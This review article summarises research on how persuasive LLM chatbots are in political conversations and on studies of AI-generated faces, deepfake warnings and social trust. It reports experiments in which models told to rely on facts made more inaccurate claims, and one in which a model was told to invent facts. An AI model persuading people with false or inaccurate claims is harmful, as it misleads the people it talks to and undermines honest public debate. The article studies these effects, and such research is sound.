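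Hackenburg and Tappin attribute LLMs' persuasiveness to the amount of information they supply. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them produce more claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. They assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy replies, such as their length, could be responsible.

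Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts and evidence. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of claims made with that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

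False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but the result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims.

Results from Chen, Kalla and Le at Yale complicate this explanation. The same instruction to rely on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a representative. It is unclear whether these suggestions caused the persuasion, because a chatbot may make them mainly to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

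### Chatbots against experts

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues are the strongest test so far of LLMs against skilled people. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and recruited people with a record of persuading others. Four groups discussed UK policies with participants by text, and the best performers in the three skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

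| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | Lead of the LLMs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the LLM and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not significant and the LLMs stayed 4.1 points ahead.

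The LLMs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and pace (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while LLMs had written 294 words almost instantly. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. This is better evidence for the information explanation than the *Science* study's correlations, although the restriction changed length, speed and content together.

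It also helps explain the GPT-4 experiment. GPT-4 and the consultants wrote messages of similar length, and the consultants did not have to write theirs during a live chat, so GPT-4 could not win by producing more text. On left-leaning positions, where the consultants were arguing for their own side, GPT-4 had no clear lead. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that LLMs and skilled people are about equally persuasive when given equal space.

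The choice of issues also matters. In the 2026 experiments, the LLMs' lead was 8.7 points among people who initially mostly disagreed and 3.7 points among those who initially mostly agreed, which is consistent with a ceiling effect.

### Would it matter in an election?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that LLMs will swing elections. The researchers paid people for their attention, mostly measured opinions within minutes, and never measured votes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video advert's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, and the median answer was 14%.

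Voters also have to be willing to talk to a chatbot. When the researchers advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison heavily favours chatbots, because it assumes that adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect and that chatbots keep all of it. If adverts keep 14%, the experts' median estimate, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter for adverts.

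Voters may also resent the practice. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by a human, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. But they were no less willing to take part, so it is uncertain how much their disapproval would limit a campaign's reach.

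The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their opinions, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A single conversation long before an election would probably change few votes.

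Persuasion researchers reply that LLMs can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the study with canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an LLM raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence. Signing a petition and donating part of a bonus are smaller steps than changing a vote, and the researchers could not detect an effect on donations when they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

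The petition study also suggests that opinion surveys may be measuring the wrong thing. The chatbots that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the instruction to rely on facts changed opinions the most but gained the fewest signatures. Chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but the signatures they gained came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore get more out of an LLM by using it to mobilise existing supporters, an effect that a study of opinions would miss.

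As for exposure, participants in the *Science* study could have stopped after two turns and still received their fee, but on average they continued for seven. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But ordinary use may have little effect unless someone has told the chatbot to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a position shifted opinions, while models that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect.

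Both camps accept that people may not want long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. In the 2025 preprint of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors call this a "critical bottleneck". The camps disagree mainly about how long it will last.

### Which of these views are Tsakiris's

As a co-author of the GPT-4 paper, Tsakiris endorsed its conclusions that role-play adds little, that LLMs can rival experts, that campaigns may therefore adopt LLMs, and that researchers should test them on people. He did not co-author any of the later experiments described here. Hackenburg, Tappin and their other co-authors proposed the information explanation, warned about accuracy and claimed that LLMs now beat experts in text conversations.

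Tsakiris might not accept all of them. His theory of visceral politics gives bodily feelings a central role in political behaviour, while the information explanation is that persuasion comes from the number of claims. The petition study may fit his theory better, since an appeal to emotion was among the strategies that gained more signatures than facts about the issue did. That is only an inference from his theory, though, and none of these experiments measured participants' bodily feelings.

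## Experiments on artificial faces, machine-written text and trust

Tsakiris's experiments with artificial media used faces rather than arguments. In *On the realness of people who do not exist*, Raffaele Tucciarelli, Neza Vehar and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can recognise computer-generated faces, and whether they rely more on information that seems to come from a face they think is real. Tsakiris led the lab and helped conceive the studies and write the paper, while Tucciarelli and Vehar designed the experiments.

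The artificial faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into an image of a face. The discriminator receives either that image or a photograph of a real person and classifies it as real or fake. Training adjusts both networks based on the discriminator's errors, so the discriminator gets better at detecting fakes and the generator gets better at producing convincing ones. This continues until the discriminator can hardly tell generated faces from real ones.

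### Do GAN faces look more real than real ones?

Groups of four people first rated 100 GAN faces and 100 real ones, and the researchers kept the 50 of each kind that looked most real, so the GAN faces they used were not typical. They reasoned that anyone who wanted to deceive people would also pick the most realistic images.

In Study 1, 107 people saw each face for three seconds and judged whether it was real. They knew that some were artificial. The odds of a "real" judgement were 1.77 times as high for GAN faces as for real ones (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.49), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted in their pre-registration.

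The odds ratio makes the difference look bigger than it was. The published averages imply that participants judged roughly 66% of GAN faces and 62% of real faces to be real (the paper doesn't report these percentages). The odds ratio is higher than these percentages suggest partly because it comes from a model that holds attractiveness constant. Participants were less likely to judge attractive faces to be real, and the GAN faces were more attractive, so adjusting for attractiveness widens the gap.

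This is also a problem for an explanation Tsakiris has offered. He suggests that less attractive faces may be more typical, and that GAN faces seem real because they resemble people's mental template of a face. But if less attractive faces seem more real, the GAN faces should have seemed less real.

New participants judged the same faces in two later studies. By the same measure of accuracy, two groups performed at chance and a third did slightly better, so they did not repeat the mistake from Study 1. The studies therefore support the claim that people can barely tell good GAN faces from real ones, but the evidence that GAN faces look more real comes mainly from Study 1.

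Study 4 tested how much the selection mattered by including faces that the researchers had rejected, some with flaws such as blurry teeth or badly drawn earrings. Among the rejected faces, the odds of a "real" judgement were about a third lower for GAN faces than for real ones, but there was no difference among the selected faces.

### What counting letters can show about trust

For Study 2, 55 of the original participants came back three months later to estimate how many letters were on a screen. On each trial they saw one of the 100 faces, followed by a cloud of As with a number above it, supposedly that person's estimate. Every cloud had 200 letters, but their spacing varied so that the total seemed to change. The researchers told participants that the real people had tried hard to give a correct estimate, while an algorithm had produced the GAN faces' numbers at random. In fact, all the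 numbers were random, with an average of 200. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

The researchers measured conformity by the gap between a participant's answer and the suggested number, with a smaller gap meaning more conformity. They expected people to conform more to GAN faces but found no difference in the pre-registered comparison (p = 0.837). They then ran an exploratory analysis based on how each participant had judged the faces three months earlier. The gap was about 8% smaller for faces the participant had judged to be real (p = 0.001), whether or not they were real.

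The task has advantages as a measure of trust, because it records what people do and gives them a reason to do it well. But participants had heard that only real people's numbers were worth using. Anyone who believed this would rely more on faces that looked real, so the result mainly shows that people acted on their guesses about which faces were real, not that a real-looking face inspires trust by itself. Using a stranger's number in a guessing game is also very different from believing a news report or changing one's mind about immigration.

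Study 3 tested a warning on two new groups of 116 people. One group learned at the start that some faces were artificial and that people use such faces, for example, in fake social media profiles that could influence politics. The other group learned this only after the letter task. Both groups heard that some of the people had tried to estimate well and others had answered at random.

The warned group conformed less (p = 0.016), to both real and artificial faces. The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the warned person's answer would be further from the suggested number about 59% of the time. The groups differed in how often they copied the suggested number exactly, but not detectably in how close their other answers came to it. Because the warning mentioned malicious uses, it is unclear whether people reacted to the existence of artificial faces or to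 hearing that they are dangerous.

### The claim that people trust artificial faces more

Royal Holloway's publicity piece *People's trust of 'fake faces'* (2022) claims more than the results support. It states that participants were more likely to trust artificial faces than real ones, and that this made them more susceptible to misinformation. The only direct comparison of conformity found no such difference. A large difference was unlikely. If people call 66% of GAN faces and 62% of real faces real, and their answers are 8% closer to the suggested number when they think a face is real, the average gap between their answers and the suggested number would be less than 0.5% smaller for GAN faces.

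Tsakiris also overstated the effect of the warning. The study found a small effect on one kind of information, but he said in the press release that once people realise there are AI images about, "their whole trust of any information given to them is drastically reduced".

The following month, in *Deepfakes*, Tsakiris (2023) described the finding more carefully, as more trust in faces that people had judged to be real, even if they were artificial. His main concern is social trust, the trust people extend to strangers. People normally assume that others are truthful, and he argues that fake profiles, and the knowledge that they exist, could weaken this assumption. People might then have to put their effort into working out who is speaking instead of thinking about what the person is saying.

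Better evidence supports a different claim, that artificial faces *look* more trustworthy. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 223 people rated GAN faces 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports a similar result for faces made by diffusion models, a newer technology that turns random noise into an image step by step. On a scale from 1 to 7, real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70.

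Participants gave first impressions of photographs and didn't have to rely on the faces for anything. According to the abstract of *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, the diffusion faces were less photorealistic than the GAN faces but received the highest trust ratings. This doesn't fit the idea that people trust artificial faces because they think they are real. Alexis McGuire, who led the study, suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness through different psychological mechanisms.

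### Can people still recognise artificial faces?

Recent findings conflict on how well people can detect AI-generated faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT to create an image of an invented person to match each of 96 photographs, then adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of the new images to resemble the originals. People did worse than chance at telling the artificial images from the real ones. They also could not distinguish artificial images of celebrities from real photographs, and knowing the celebrity's face helped only modestly. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people performed clearly better.

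| Study | Participants | Artificial faces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster University | 169 | GAN and diffusion faces | 58.4% |
| Kramer and colleagues, first experiment | 110 | ChatGPT images matched to photographs | 43% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | 54 | Generated faces, cropped and in greyscale | about 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Diffusion faces | 65.5% |

The studies differ in how the researchers generated, selected and edited the images, so the table doesn't show whether people are getting better or worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Ivory and colleagues' participants called about 74% of real faces and 43% of artificial ones real, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. But these participants had studied labelled examples first, and none was over 30. Tucciarelli and colleagues had found that older participants were more likely to judge GAN faces real.

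The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces* (2026) reports that students identified only 33% of artificial faces. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because anyone who calls most faces real will miss most of the artificial ones. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of 30 other people, who did not know that any faces were artificial, and found different responses to real and artificial faces. The university presents this as the brain recognising fakes that the conscious mind misses, but the difference could also be because people found the artificial faces more attractive and familiar.

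Tsakiris's group has also looked for a bodily component in such judgements. *Real is the new sexy* (2024) cites a 2020 preprint on news photographs by Azevedo, Tucciarelli, Tsakiris and others. According to the preprint's title, "feeling in seeing" predicts whether the images seem real. The face studies did not measure bodily responses, so they can't show whether the same is true of faces.

### Who do readers think wrote a message?

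The GPT-4 experiment included a similar test for text. After reading all three messages, participants chose the most likely author from a list that included a student, an activist, a politician and an AI language model. According to the supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 25.0% of those who had read the consultants' messages chose the AI. For GPT-4's messages, the figure was 27.1% without role-play, 25.3% when it played a Republican and 18.8% when it played a Democrat. Participants suspected AI authorship about equally often for GPT-4 and the consultants, so this suspicion probably did not favour either in the comparison of their persuasiveness.

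Hackenburg and his co-authors, including Tsakiris, compare these figures with earlier surveys. Only 5% of participants suspected an AI in an experiment from early 2023, and about 15% did in one from mid-2023. People suspected human writers of being AI just as often, so the researchers conclude that readers can't tell the difference and have become suspicious of all text.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, at least for short political messages. The evidence that suspicion is growing is indirect:

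- The authors give no earlier figure for human-written messages in particular, so we don't know whether suspicion of human writers has risen.
- The three surveys used different messages. The authors say that the first used the same question and recruitment platform as theirs, but about a quarter of their own participants came from a second platform.
- Putting an AI on the list suggests the idea. The paper and its supplement describe the list differently, but with seven to nine options, random guessing would produce 11% to 14%.
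- Some consultants might have used an AI tool, which would make some of the guesses correct.

The researchers also did not ask whether participants trusted the messages. To connect suspicion with trust, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* cites the 2022 face paper as evidence that awareness of AI makes real and artificial material harder to tell apart and can erode social trust. In the face paper, only the letter task supports the claim about trust. The paper did not test whether awareness makes the material harder to tell apart, because both groups in Study 3 knew about artificial faces by the time they classified them.

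A later paper, *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, gives more direct evidence that suspicion reduces trust. People who only suspected that an image was artificial, or were unsure, trusted its source less, by about as much as people who saw an explicit label. The researchers could not assign suspicion at random, though, so people who already distrusted the source may have been quicker to suspect the image.

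### The dilemma of warnings

Tsakiris acknowledged in the 2022 press release that teaching people about artificial images may make them less gullible but also less trusting in general. Such a warning is most useful if people can then tell genuine material from fake. If they can't, they can only trust everything a little less, including genuine sources. Where most profiles are genuine, most of the trust lost is trust in real people.

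An experiment that used only real faces illustrates the risk. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, 150 people rated 109 photographs, then saw them again after the researchers told them that about half were AI-generated. They judged about 44% to be fake, according to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated*. That figure isn't a good measure of everyday suspicion, because telling people that about half the images are artificial encourages them to reject about half. Attractive faces were less likely to seem fake, the opposite of the 2022 result.

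Warnings about video have a similar effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three pre-registered experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist made viewers less convinced of the person's guilt, but no more likely to think that the video was a deepfake. The warning would presumably have weakened belief in a genuine confession too. Ivory and colleagues cite work by McGuire and others in which training also increased scepticism without improving accuracy.

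A warning about a specific item avoids some of this harm. In the same video experiments, a specific warning persuaded more viewers that the video was fake, but the video still influenced people who believed the warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found only a modest benefit from warnings.

Labels can also affect the material around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which warnings on some items made the unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. It also describes a study of Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which attributing a profile to an AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that readers on Amazon are in this situation,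 because they can suspect any book and have no way to check. The same is true in most places where people read about politics.

AI labels may reduce the credibility of content more than its persuasiveness. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelled content seemed less accurate to readers, but that the label had limited effects on their interest and their support for the policy under discussion.

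In his 2023 article, Tsakiris advises people to run reverse image searches and to be wary of profiles with little personal information or very many followers. An image search can expose a stolen photograph, but it will find no earlier copies of a newly generated face or of many genuine private photographs. People who are wary of sparse profiles will also suspect real users who value their privacy.

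He puts more hope in better detection algorithms built into social media platforms. These would relieve people of a judgement they make badly, and could direct suspicion at particular images instead of at everyone. However, Sulimani and colleagues consider current tools too inaccurate. Ivory and colleagues note early evidence that algorithmic feedback improves people's performance, but also a risk that people will rely on it too much.
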